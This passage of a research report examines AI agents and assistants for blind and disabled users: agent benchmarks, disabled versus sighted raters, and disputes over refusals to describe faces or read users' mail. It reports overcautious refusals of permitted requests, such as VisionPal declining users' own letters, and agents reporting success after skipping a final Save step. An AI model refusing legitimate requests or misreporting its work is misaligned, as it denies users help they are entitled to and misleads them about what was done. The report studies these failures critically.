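By these figures, Morae's overall lead over Operator holds only if more than about 42% of tasks require a pause. In the field study, about 38% of the tasks that the agent reported completing involved an unclear choice, and with that mix Operator would have been slightly ahead. About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early. But the comparison treats an unwanted question as no better than a choice the user never hears about, and many users would disagree.

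Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each of three agents. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI, and all ten preferred Morae. They also took longer with Morae (129 seconds, compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI). If these times are averages over all attempts, the total time, including failed attempts, works out to roughly 200 seconds per completed task for each agent, because the faster agents failed more often.

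The agents differed in more than their pauses. Morae ran in the participant's own browser and played sounds for clicks, typing and completion. Operator worked in a remote browser and sent back pictures of it, so participants could not check its work with their own screen readers. This probably explains some of their preference for Morae. One participant said they were often unsure whether Operator had changed a calendar event.

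### Agents restricted to a keyboard or a magnified screen

An agent that works the way its user does might be easier to follow and take over from. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can do this. They asked eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people to do 60 everyday tasks in Windows, then gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under three conditions.

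| | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision people | 85% | 211 seconds |
| Claude with mouse and keyboard | 78% | 325 seconds |
| Claude with keyboard only | 42% | 651 seconds |
| Claude with the screen magnified to 150% | 28% | 1,072 seconds |

An open model, Qwen3-VL, completed 20% of the tasks with a mouse and keyboard and none in the other two conditions.

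The keyboard condition only roughly imitates using a screen reader. Claude could still see the whole screen, but it didn't receive the screen reader's speech, which blind users use to know where they are on the screen. Its low score shows that it was bad at using a keyboard when working from screenshots. It might do better if it also received the speech.

The blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks than Claude did under any condition, and took less time. They had used screen readers for 14 years on average, so beginners might gain more from an agent. Experts could also gain from one on unfamiliar tasks. None of the eight recorded part of the screen, which required keyboard shortcuts they did not know, whereas all the sighted participants did it by dragging the mouse.

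Unlike the agent, these participants also waited for the screen reader to finish, often repeated an action to make sure it had worked, and listened for confirmations such as "Saved." Claude often skipped only the last step, such as clicking Save when exporting a PDF or Apply when changing a setting. Kodandaram and colleagues found the same kind of mistake, which suggests that it isn't limited to one system. Checking that the file exists before reporting success would catch many such errors.

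Claude's 78% probably overstates how well it would do with users' own requests. A newer version, Sonnet 4.6, completed only 48.5% of the commands from OLLA's users. The two studies differed in software and scoring, but also in their instructions. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues wrote theirs carefully, often naming the file, the folder and the desired result.

### What users wanted from an agent

OLLA's users did not always want it to do the whole task. In interviews after the three weeks, they asked for explanations of unfamiliar screens before anything happened, so they could decide whether to go ahead themselves. When they got stuck partway, some wanted to hear where they were and what they could do next, without the agent taking over. Blind participants in the study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues wanted similar things, as well as an easy way to undo an agent's actions.

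Participants particularly wanted control over steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or changing settings. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one of OLLA's users said. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026), 12 visually impaired Koreans shopped by voice with Operator. They repeatedly asked it to double-check before adding anything to the cart, and found they could compare only about three products at once.

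Some OLLA users hoped to learn from it so they could do the task themselves next time. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen and colleagues) presents AskEase, an assistant that teaches users to do a task instead of doing it for them. It uses screenshots, recent screen-reader speech and software manuals to give step-by-step keyboard instructions. Twelve screen-reader users completed more unfamiliar tasks with AskEase than with their usual tools, such as search engines and AI assistants, and found the work less demanding. The study did not compare AskEase with an agent that does the task, so it doesn't show that teaching works better than automation. But people who follow the steps hear the screen reader's feedback along the way, so they have a better chance of noticing that a file was not saved.

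### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asked for approval before every click would save people little effort, and they might start approving things without listening. One way to decide when the agent should ask is to compare the time a question takes with the time a mistake would be expected to waste. For example, with invented numbers, if a question takes 15 seconds to hear and answer, and a wrong choice takes five minutes to discover and undo, asking saves time on average when the agent is more than 5% likely to choose wrongly. If the mistake takes 30 seconds to discover and undo, that threshold rises to 50%.

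By this reasoning, blind users may need the agent to ask more questions than sighted users do, because they often take longer to discover and correct mistakes. The right number also varies from person to person. One participant in the Morae study was comfortable letting the agent proceed alone but thought other blind people might want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this.

This calculation requires an agent to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, which models have done badly. It is safer to require confirmation for certain kinds of action, such as paying, deleting or sending, however confident the model is. Sakib and colleagues also argue for confirmation before irreversible steps, since calling a sighted volunteer doesn't help after a message has been sent. For smaller decisions, Shin and colleagues recommend that the agent state what it has selected instead of asking, so that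 the user only has to respond if the choice is wrong.

Confirmation can fail because the agent may read back what it tried to enter instead of what is on the form, leading the user to approve a mistake. Morae let users ask a second model to check the result, but that model could be wrong too. If the form is accessible, users have a much better check, which is to read it with their own screen reader before the agent submits it.

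### Tasks that people kept from the agent

Some of OLLA's users did not let it handle banking, passwords or personal documents. Some kept using the agent but gave up on particular kinds of task after repeated failures. For example, after OLLA failed at advanced formatting in Word, some avoided similar tasks in OneNote.

GPT-5's 52.5% therefore applies only to the tasks people chose to give it. When people give up on hard tasks, an agent can look better than it is. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 easy commands and 20 of 100 hard ones, for a success rate of 50%. If people then give it only half as many hard commands, its rate rises to 60%, even though the agent hasn't improved.

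The effect of withholding sensitive tasks is harder to predict, because paying a bill may take no more steps than formatting a page. The studies offer little evidence about the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm. The shoppers in Shin and colleagues' study stopped before payment, and Peng and colleagues instructed their agent not to complete purchases or delete stored documents by itself.

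## Comparisons of disabled and non-disabled people's judgments

Developers train and test AI models on people's ratings, and many of the raters will never depend on the answers they rate. A few studies have asked disabled and non-disabled people to judge the same material. Blind and sighted people largely agree about which image descriptions are good. They disagree more about whether to believe a wrong answer about an image, partly because only sighted people can compare the answer with the image.

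### Descriptions in context

*Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings of 68 image descriptions by 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people. Crowd workers had written the descriptions for pictures in Wikipedia articles. Raters read the article and the description, then scored the description from 1 to 5 on questions such as its overall quality, how well it let them imagine the picture and whether its details were relevant. Sighted raters scored each description before seeing the picture and again afterward.

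The two groups' ratings correlated significantly on every question, whether or not the sighted raters had seen the picture. This is the best evidence that sighted people can tell which descriptions blind people will like. But with only 68 descriptions, even a correlation of about 0.24 would be significant. Correlations also don't show whether the groups gave similar scores, since they would be just as high if one group rated everything a point lower.

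Both groups cared about context. One picture showed a gazebo with a sculpture in front of it, and a description that mentioned only the gazebo would suit an article on gazebos but not one on sculpture. Blind and low-vision people's ratings of overall quality depended about as much on a description's relevance to the article as on whether they could imagine the picture.

Blind and low-vision people tended to rate longer image descriptions more highly, and length accounted for 15% of the variation in their overall ratings. Sighted people showed no such tendency, possibly because guidelines for describing images often recommend brevity. A developer who relied on sighted raters could therefore end up with a model that leaves out details blind readers want.

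Automatic metrics did worse than sighted people. CLIPScore, which estimates how well a text matches a picture, usually scored a picture's own description higher than a random one, but its scores had no significant correlation with either group's ratings. Another metric, SPURTS, scores only the wording. Its scores correlated with blind and low-vision people's overall ratings mostly because both tended to be higher for longer descriptions.

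Kreiss and colleagues then adapted CLIPScore to take the article into account. Its correlation with overall ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.20 for blind and low-vision people, and from 0.14 to 0.33 for sighted people who had seen the picture. Both correlations were still weak, and the one with sighted people's ratings was stronger.

### Believing a wrong answer

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared how 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people judged answers to questions from VizWiz, a collection of blind people's photos and questions. Experienced human describers and two models, GPT-4V and Gemini, wrote the answers. Participants ranked the answers and rated qualities such as relevance, helpfulness and plausibility. The researchers also varied whether sighted raters saw the photo and whether blind and low-vision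 raters heard a short description of it.

Every group ranked Gemini's answers last. Sighted people who saw the photos said they marked Gemini down for giving incorrect information. Blind and low-vision people found all three kinds of answer plausible, rating them 0.84 out of 1 on average. In a separate test on 600 questions, Gemini's answers were 46% accurate and GPT-4V's were 68% accurate. Gemini declined to answer 14% of the questions that crowd workers had marked as unanswerable, compared with 82% for GPT-4V.

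Huh and colleagues conclude that sighted people who have not seen the photo are not a strong proxy for blind raters. Blind and low-vision raters tended to find wrong answers more plausible and extra details less relevant. For example, they disliked hearing about a shirt's surroundings when the question was about its color. This seems to conflict with their preference for long descriptions in the study by Kreiss and colleagues, but people may want more detail when reading an article than when asking a specific question.

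Sighted people's judgments varied too. The expert describers answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had considered impossible, and failed to answer 61 of the other 370. The two groups therefore disagreed about whether 160 of the 600 questions could be answered, although both could see the photos.

### Dividing the work

Sighted people could check the facts while blind people judge whether a description is useful. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in *Sightation Counts*. They had models write four descriptions of each of about 1,000 school science diagrams. Thirty sighted people rated the descriptions, chose the ones they preferred and picked out the best sentences. The researchers used these judgments to train two sizes of the Qwen2-VL model.

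Eight blind or low-vision teachers at schools for visually impaired students then compared descriptions from before and after. They rated five qualities, including brevity and usefulness for answering questions about the diagram. The table gives the average change in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In some versions, the model first wrote questions and answers about the diagram and used them as a guide.

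| What changed | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training and guide together | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Training only | +0.49 | −0.17 |
| Training, with the guide in both versions | +0.52 | +0.01 |

Training on sighted people's judgments helped the smaller model but not the larger one. Most of the larger model's gain from combining the training with the guide came from shorter descriptions, which several of the teachers had asked for. The paper's introduction claims an average gain in usefulness of 1.67 standard deviations for the smaller model, but averaging the three usefulness ratings in the paper's tables gives about 0.5 at most. With eight teachers, even the smaller gains are uncertain.

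Sighted people checked the facts, but their preferences also determined what the models learned, and the blind and low-vision teachers only judged the results. Kang and colleagues themselves cite a study by Alan Lundgard and Arvind Satyanarayan in which blind and sighted readers differed significantly over what was useful in a chart description. A clearer test would have sighted people remove false descriptions and blind people choose among the rest.

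### Remarks about disability

Sight doesn't help a person judge how hurtful a remark is. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 social media comments and classed 175 as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. They had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people each rate up to ten comments on scales from 1 to 10, and gave the same task to four language models.

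| Average rating | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled people did, and the two groups gave the other comments nearly the same scores. The models differed from each other by more than the two groups did. Replacing Gemini with Claude would raise the average ableism rating by 2.7 points.

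The gap between disabled and non-disabled people's judgments might be smaller for ordinary comments. Phutane and colleagues found many of the comments in their study by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something ableist, so disabled people had already objected to those comments.

A model's average rating can be close to disabled people's even if its ratings of particular comments differ from theirs. GPT-4's average toxicity rating was closer to disabled people's than Gemini's was, but Gemini's ranking of the comments was closer to theirs, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.36 for GPT-4. Adding a point or two to all of Gemini's scores would correct its average, but this kind of adjustment can't correct a model's ranking.

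GPT-4 gave a toxicity score of 3.80 to a comment that autism is a gift because it makes people smart, while disabled people gave it 9.67. Claude and Llama made the opposite mistake with a comment warning that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. They rated the warning as fairly ableist, at 6.6 and 6.0, while disabled people rated it 1.33. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in four models, which tended to judge remarks about autistic people by keywords, whereas human annotators considered the context and who was speaking.

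Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations of why comments were ableist, and many found them vague, clinical or condescending. But reviewers disagreed about how strong the wording should be. One thought the language slightly over the top and suggested a more informal tone. Another objected when Llama called a comment "potentially condescending," because in their view it plainly was condescending.

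These reviewers saw only explanations from models, so they might have been just as critical of explanations written by people. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which disabled participants evaluated notes on ableist language written by GPT-4o and by trained members of the disability community. The participants agreed equally with both sets of notes.

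Ratings can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) let 56 disabled people in 19 focus groups question a chatbot about disability. Its answers focused on physical disabilities and portrayed disabled people as sad, lonely or wanting someone to fix them. As the paper's title suggests, someone may object to such an answer without calling it offensive, so a form that asked only about offensiveness could miss the objection. The study had no non-disabled group, so it can't show whether non-disabled people would have noticed the same problems. Gadiraju and colleagues suggest having disabled people help developers design the rating task itself.

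### When users and an expert disagree

Disabled people sometimes like an answer that a specialist considers bad advice. *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) had 11 autistic workers discuss problems at work with two chatbots. One ran on GPT-4, and the other was really a graduate student who had consulted a job coach about how to support a neurodivergent coworker. Nine of the 11 workers preferred GPT-4. Its average helpfulness rating was 5.75 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.20 for the student, and it also scored higher for understanding and dependability.

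A counselor and job coach who specializes in preparing neurodivergent people for work then read the conversations. She called GPT-4's advice to keep written records of a conflict "perfect," but doubted much of the rest. The advice to be approachable didn't explain how, and the advice to embrace their unique qualities worried her because those qualities had often caused her clients trouble. The advice also tended to assume a difficult meeting would go well, so someone who followed it when asking for accommodations might be unprepared for a refusal.

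The participants and the counselor agreed on some points. Four participants, like the counselor, worried that GPT-4 made assumptions about their situation, and the counselor agreed that people badly needed help at the moment a problem came up. Participants mostly praised how GPT-4 gave advice, such as its clear lists, speed and privacy. GPT-4 was compared with a student, so the comparison can't show that participants would have preferred it to the counselor.

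When disabled and non-disabled people disagree about an AI assistant's advice, whose judgment should count depends on what they disagree about. If GPT-4 advises a disabled worker to make more eye contact, the worker is the best judge of whether fitting in is worth the discomfort. Many counselors might say it is, but they would be judging how someone else should live. Whether a supervisor will react badly to a request for accommodations is a question of fact, and a counselor has probably seen more such requests than the worker.

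The counselor's predictions may still be wrong, because she was only one counselor and Jang and colleagues did not follow up on what happened when people took the advice. A better study would record what workers wanted, give them advice from a chatbot or a coach, and ask some weeks later whether they had got what they wanted. The workers would then set the goal, but their first impressions would not decide whether the advice had worked.

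Training a model only on their preferences would also be risky. The student often asked questions before giving advice, which seven participants found off-putting, while GPT-4 usually guessed the details and answered at once. Training on these participants' choices might make a model ask even fewer questions, although the quality of its advice could depend on the missing details.

### Substitutes for disabled raters

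Developers have practical reasons to use non-disabled people's ratings instead of disabled people's. Kreiss and colleagues paid blind and low-vision participants $75 each and most sighted participants $6.15. The blind and low-vision participants also answered open-ended questions, so the difference overstates the extra cost of their ratings. Recruiting them was slow because the crowdwork platforms were inaccessible. Recruitment may be easier now. Phutane and colleagues recruited 170 disabled people through the survey site Prolific, 55 of them blind or with low vision.

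A sighted person wearing a blindfold is a poor substitute for a blind person in testing an AI assistant. *ToPSen* (2025) cites research in which non-disabled people who simulated a disability often focused on feeling helpless instead of learning what living with it was like. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) adds that such exercises can lower people's opinion of what disabled people can do. A newly blindfolded rater might want an assistant to explain everything, while an experienced blind user would find that tedious.

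Withholding the picture from sighted raters is a milder version of blindfolding them. It worked fairly well for Kreiss and colleagues, who asked about the quality and relevance of descriptions, but not for Huh and colleagues, who also asked whether answers were likely to be true. The method may therefore be good enough for comparing how descriptions are written, but it can't show how readily blind people will believe a mistake.

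Caregivers and teachers know more about disabled people's lives than crowd workers do, but none of these studies directly compares their ratings with those of the people they support. Kang and colleagues came close by including nine sighted teachers of visually impaired students, but they asked them to estimate general usefulness and asked the blind and low-vision teachers about three specific uses, so the answers aren't comparable. Relatives can also misjudge what someone needs. One of Jang's participants called asking her mother for advice "50/50 dangerous," and another had stopped asking her husband. Still, some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't complete a rating form, and a caregiver's account of their reactions may be better than leaving them out.

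Researchers sometimes do the rating themselves. For *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025), they chose the better of two descriptions for each of 92 photos, judging mainly by whether a description answered the question a blind person had asked about the photo. This left less room for their own taste.

The cheapest substitute for disabled participants is a model instructed to answer as a disabled person would. *UXAgent* (2025) cites a study that simulated 1,052 people's answers to a social science survey with 85% accuracy, but predicting survey answers is different from judging a description as a blind person would.

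*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) tested how consistently five models could play students with different degrees of ADHD. Moderate cases were the least stable, in both the characters' self-descriptions and observers' ratings of their behavior. If other disabilities show the same pattern, simulations would be least reliable for people with partial or borderline conditions, who are common. When the models played an ordinary student, they reported moderate ADHD traits, though observers saw few signs of them in the conversation. A simulated user's opinions may therefore be a poor guide even to its own behavior.

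A model playing a disabled user may also rely on stereotypes. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) cites research in which models gave more stereotyped and less accurate answers to questions that mentioned disability. A model that portrays disabled people as lonely and wanting a cure could give the user it plays the same views, and then approve of answers that Gadiraju's participants disliked.

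None of these studies compares simulated blind raters with real ones, but Kreiss and colleagues have released data that would allow this comparison. A model could be prompted to rate the same 68 descriptions as a blind reader would. Its ratings would have to predict blind and low-vision people's overall ratings better than description length does, which correlates with them at about 0.39. They would also have to predict them better than sighted people's ratings do, or there would be little reason to use the model except cost.

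### Do sighted raters teach models to guess?

Human ratings may have taught models to guess instead of admitting uncertainty. The hypothesis that sighted raters caused this assumes that they reward guesses more than blind raters do, and that models learn this from them.

Huh's results give some reason to doubt the difference between blind and sighted people's ratings. Blind and low-vision people said in interviews that expressions of uncertainty affected their trust, and they trusted Gemini's brief answers partly because it rarely expressed any. Sighted people who could see the photos marked it down for mistakes. If developers simply replaced those sighted raters with blind ones, a model might learn to guess more.

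But people can trust an answer without preferring it. Blind and low-vision people still ranked Gemini's answers below those from GPT-4V and the human describers, which expressed uncertainty more often. Training on their rankings could therefore have favored more cautious answers. Those answers were also much longer and more detailed, so the rankings don't show what people thought of the caution itself.

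An experiment could separate these effects:

1. Collect blind people's photos and questions, including some photos that don't contain the answer, and have sighted checkers establish what each photo shows.
2. For each unanswerable question, write a plausible guess and an honest answer that explains what is missing, matched for length and detail. Include answerable questions with a correct answer and an unnecessary "I can't tell," so that raters can't do well by always choosing caution.
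3. Ask separate groups to choose between the answers: sighted people who see the photo, sighted people who don't, blind people with no further information, and blind people who know which claims the checkers found to be false.
4. Train identical copies of a model on the same number of choices from each group.
5. Test the copies on new photos from blind people, counting false answers and unnecessary refusals.

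Step 3 alone would need fairly little data. Suppose sighted people chose the guess 60% of the time and blind people chose it 50% of the time. An experiment would need about 390 independent choices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more if each person made several choices. The training in step 4 would need many more.

The hypothesis would gain support if the model trained on the choices of sighted people who saw the photos guessed more often than the model trained on blind people's unaided choices. If the first model guessed less often, being able to check the answers would matter more than sharing the users' disability. If all four copies guessed equally often, the guessing would probably have another cause, perhaps benchmarks that score a wrong answer the same as no answer.

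The ratings of the blind raters who knew which claims were false would show whether dividing the work helps. These raters could still choose a rough guess over no answer if they were willing to take the risk, but unlike the other blind raters, they would know when they were choosing a guess.

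## Disputes over refusals to describe faces and private material

Training on blind people's ratings can change an assistant's answers only where its developer lets it answer. In 2023, OpenAI stopped its model from describing faces to blind testers of Be My AI, who had been getting these descriptions and badly wanted them. By late September, the testers had the descriptions back, except in Illinois. Be My AI still doesn't name people. The model behind VisionPal sometimes refused to read people their own mail. Refusing can protect a stranger who wants to stay anonymous, but it protects almost nobody when the photo shows the user's own face or a letter addressed to them.

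### How the faces disappeared and came back

Be My Eyes began testing the tool in March 2023. One early tester was Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand. When he used it on a social media picture captioned "woman with blond hair looking happy," the model added that she wore a dark blue shirt and was taking a selfie in a full-length mirror. Then the app stopped describing faces to him, with a message that they had been obscured for privacy. Mosen felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. The New York Times reported the change in July, and Deccan Herald also ran the story, as *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*.

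Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the model could identify mainly public figures. It recognized Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but not other employees, and it might misidentify someone who was only slightly famous. OpenAI also worried about what the model would say about people's gender or emotions, and about laws in Illinois and Europe that require companies to get consent before using biometric data such as a faceprint, a numerical record of a face. Most of these worries concern naming or judging people, but blurring a face also hides details such as a beard, glasses or a smile.

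OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) records that testers of the Be My Eyes app repeatedly asked for descriptions of the facial features of people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves. The app had 16,000 testers by September, and its rule on describing faces kept changing. On AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple products, one person wrote that face descriptions had been missing a little over two weeks earlier, had returned within days, and were now gone again. The app then began rejecting any photo with a face in it. David Redmond, writing for the sight-loss organization Vision Ireland, described heated arguments in Facebook groups, where some users blamed Be My Eyes.

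Be My Eyes sided with the users. In its September 18 statement, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), it agreed that identifying people raised complicated legal issues, but distinguished this from giving "basic facial and human descriptions." It argued that without such descriptions, blind people had difficulty checking their own appearance or enjoying family photos. The next morning it updated its privacy policy, and soon afterward the app was describing faces again. The company's chief executive confirmed to Redmond that the feature was working but didn't explain why.

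In an announcement by Be My Eyes (2024), its vice chair, Bryan Bashin, said that feedback and data from 19,000 blind testers had convinced OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions. The company's founder, Hans Jorgen Wiberg, had given a different account in 2023. According to Joe Lonergan, also at Vision Ireland, Wiberg said they had got around the problem by blocking the feature in Illinois. Both accounts could be true, since the complaints may have led the companies to look for a solution that included the block to reduce their legal risk. But OpenAI made the decision, and the testers could only try to persuade it.

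### What Be My AI and smart glasses allow in 2026

Be My Eyes' help page *Using Be My AI* says the app describes faces but does not identify people or give detailed information about them. It says users in Illinois still get no face descriptions because of a state law. The page calls that law 15 years old, which was true in 2023, so Be My Eyes may not have revised the answer since. Be My Eyes also advises against using the app for sensitive personal or financial information and suggests asking a trusted friend or relative instead. OpenAI made special arrangements for Be My AI, so these rules don't show how ChatGPT or another assistant would respond to the same person.

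With smart glasses, the dispute has moved from describing people's faces to identifying them by name. In June 2026, WIRED found dormant face recognition code in the phone app for Meta's glasses. *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (SmarterArticles, 2026) explains that the feature, NameTag, would have turned each face into a numerical signature and compared it with profiles on the phone, without notifying the person. Meta said it was only exploring the technology, but it had added core parts as early as January, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026).

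A month later, Meta was still considering facial recognition for its AI glasses. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, as saying that blind people's top request is "who's in the room with me?" He said they meant people they knew and weren't asking for a central database of faces. People with brain injuries had made a similar request because they struggled to remember how they knew someone. Bosworth has a product to promote and gave no figures, but the request is believable. Envision's glasses already identify specific faces, according to *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors*.

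### Refusals in the diary study

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted 59 "abstentions" among VisionPal's responses to 549 answerable questions. Of these, 28 concerned text and 15 concerned identifying people or objects. These counts don't show how many refusals concerned faces.

Describing a person was the main goal in fewer than 1% of entries, after the researchers adjusted for how much each participant used the app. Participants may rarely have wanted this, or they may have learned from earlier apps not to ask. Sensitive material, such as medical or financial details or a face, was more common and appeared in about 17% of entries.

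The refusals followed no rule that a user could have learned. One participant got several refusals when she asked about gender or eye color, while two others got descriptions of their own appearance. A man avoided a refusal by accident when he misspelled a request about someone's appearance as "Discord a man there." VisionPal was just as inconsistent about mail, reading one user's letter and refusing to read another's. Refusals that a typing error can prevent don't protect bystanders much, and they still get in the way of people who want to read their mail.

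The wording of a refusal can also cause problems for blind people. OpenAI trained its 2023 model to answer some questions about people with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," and its tests counted only short refusals as having the correct style. A sighted person who gets this answer can see that the photo is fine and guess that the question was the problem, but a blind person may suspect the photo and take another. If the question was about someone's personality, for example, the app could prevent this by adding that the picture is clear but it doesn't judge personality.

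OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and 100% of requests for inferences that the picture didn't support. The evaluations in its system card did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests. A developer that measures only refusals of risky requests can improve its score by making its model refuse more requests of every kind.

### Describing, guessing and naming

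Suppose a blind man at a party takes a photo and asks an AI assistant about a woman by the door. The objections to answering depend on what he asks.

| Question | Her privacy | Risk of a wrong guess | Biometric law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does she look like? | She loses little, because everyone there can see her | Mostly ordinary errors, such as the wrong hair color | Disputed |
| Is she annoyed? What race is she? | The answer may reveal, or invent, something personal | High | Disputed |
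| Is she one of my friends? | She loses little if she has agreed to it | He may greet the wrong person | Likely to apply, because the software matches faces |
| Who is this stranger? | She loses her anonymity | He may connect her with someone else's history | Likely to apply, because the software matches faces |

Equal access is a strong argument for describing a person in a photo, since sighted people learn what someone looks like at a glance. But a glance leaves no record, while Be My AI sends the photo to OpenAI, and Be My Eyes normally keeps it for 30 days. Since 2024, Be My Eyes has promised not to share these photos with other companies for AI training, except in tests whose participants sign a separate agreement. It may share videos of volunteer calls unless the user opts out through an account, an option that passers-by filmed in the background don't have.

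A description can easily become a guess, as when "gray hair" becomes "about seventy." OpenAI intended its model to refuse requests for traits such as age and race, and for conclusions such as what job a woman has. It argued that even if a model were equally accurate for every group, its answers could still harm some people more than others. But blind people have ordinary reasons to want such guesses. Some respondents to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey used AI to identify the mood of people in photos, and a VisionPal participant asked whether two men in a festive picture seemed to be a couple. Sighted people make guesses like these all the time, but they can revise them as they watch. A blind person who is told that a woman looks annoyed has less chance of finding out that she was squinting into the light.

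Race, gender and disability are harder still to describe, because they depend partly on how people identify themselves, which a photo can't show. In *It's Complicated* (2021), Cynthia Bennett and colleagues interviewed screen reader users who were also people of color, non-binary or transgender about how image descriptions should handle these traits. They rely on descriptions of other people, and descriptions can misrepresent them too. Leaving these traits out can also deprive blind readers of information. If everyone in a photo of a company's board is white and male, sighted readers will notice, but blind readers won't learn this from a description that mentions only "eight people in suits". Reporting visible details, such as dark brown skin, a headscarf or a wheelchair, gives blind readers much of the evidence sighted readers have without claiming to know how anyone identifies.

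Describing a user's own face doesn't put a bystander's privacy at risk, but it may give the user a judgment they can't check. Helena Lewis-Smith, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, warns that AI lets blind people compare themselves with what it might consider the perfect version of them. When Redmond jokingly asked Be My AI whether he was a fine specimen of a man, it replied that he appeared well-presented and had a pleasant demeanor. Someone who asked in earnest might take that answer too seriously, which is much less of a risk with a question about eye color.

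The argument from equal access supports recognizing friends, and arguably politicians and film stars, but not naming strangers, since sighted people can't learn a stranger's name by looking either. OpenAI asked in 2023 whether visually impaired people should get special consideration in these questions. Descriptions have little need for a special rule because they are mostly harmless whoever hears them. An exemption for naming strangers would either require blind people to prove their blindness or let anyone claim it, including a stalker.

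Recognizing only people the user knows would also produce fewer wrong names. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software confuses two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, and a blind woman's glasses capture 500 strangers in a day. If her phone stores 200 friends, the software makes 100,000 comparisons and gives her about one wrong name a day. With a database of a million people, each stranger would match about ten wrong entries. A blind wearer might greet a stranger as her brother, a mistake that a sighted wearer would notice.

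### What the Illinois law covers

The Illinois law counts a "scan of hand or face geometry" as a biometric identifier. Its definition, reprinted in the Illinois General Assembly's bill to amend the law, *SB2051*, excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height. The words "a tall woman with brown hair" are therefore not a biometric identifier, but a lawyer could argue that the model had to scan her face to produce them. Mondaq's *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers* describes lawsuits that accuse companies of using AI to generate biometric information "behind the scenes" from ordinary audio or video.

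Be My Eyes believes its descriptions of faces are legal, but it blocks them in Illinois because earlier lawsuits cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars. The block depends on where the user is, not on who is in the photo, even though the law that prompted it is meant to protect people in Illinois. A blind mother in Chicago can't get a description of her own son's face, but a user in Ohio with the same photo can.

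### The user's consent and other people's

In their report for the American Foundation for the Blind, Hanuschock and Silverman tell developers not to "censor content in visual descriptions or captions without the user's consent." A few survey respondents had asked for something similar. One, a sighted person with a physical disability, wanted the AI to describe virtually any photo without objecting to adult content. A deaf or hard-of-hearing respondent wanted uncensored captions even when children might be watching. These were individual suggestions, so they don't show how many disabled people agree.

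Adult images illustrate why the foundation's rule makes sense, because a human helper is a poor substitute. In a discussion on AppleVis (2023), users thought showing such material to a Be My Eyes volunteer could be traumatic and would quickly get the user banned. One saw good arguments for having AI describe it but thought doing so was too risky for Be My AI at the time.

The case for reading a letter addressed to the user is even stronger. By the time the model refuses, the app has already sent the photo to the company, so the refusal only keeps the letter from the person it was written to, who may then have to show it to a neighbor. Someone could photograph another person's letter, but sighted people can already read other people's letters without an app. VisionPal's frequent errors in reading text are a better reason for caution, but they justify declining to read blurred letters rather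 than sensitive ones. Many blind people would rather not send such papers to a technology company at all, but they should make that decision themselves.

The best reply to the foundation is that users can't consent on behalf of other people. Redmond compares the problem to that of a taxi driver who doesn't want a guide dog in the car. Society has long accepted that the blind passenger's right comes first. Redmond asks, without answering, whether a blind person's right to an accurate description should also outweigh the objections of people who don't want AI to analyze their faces.

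The comparison seems fair for descriptions, because they reveal little about the person in the photo that passers-by can't already see. It doesn't hold for naming strangers, because a woman hiding from a violent ex-partner could be put in danger, while the driver only has to put up with a dog for one journey. The foundation may not have meant its rule to cover naming, since it mentions only descriptions and captions.

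### Comparing the remedies

Refusing to describe faces to anyone is a simple rule, but it affects blind users more because sighted users can look at the picture themselves. In 2023, some users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot who uploaded pictures of people got a message that "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat."

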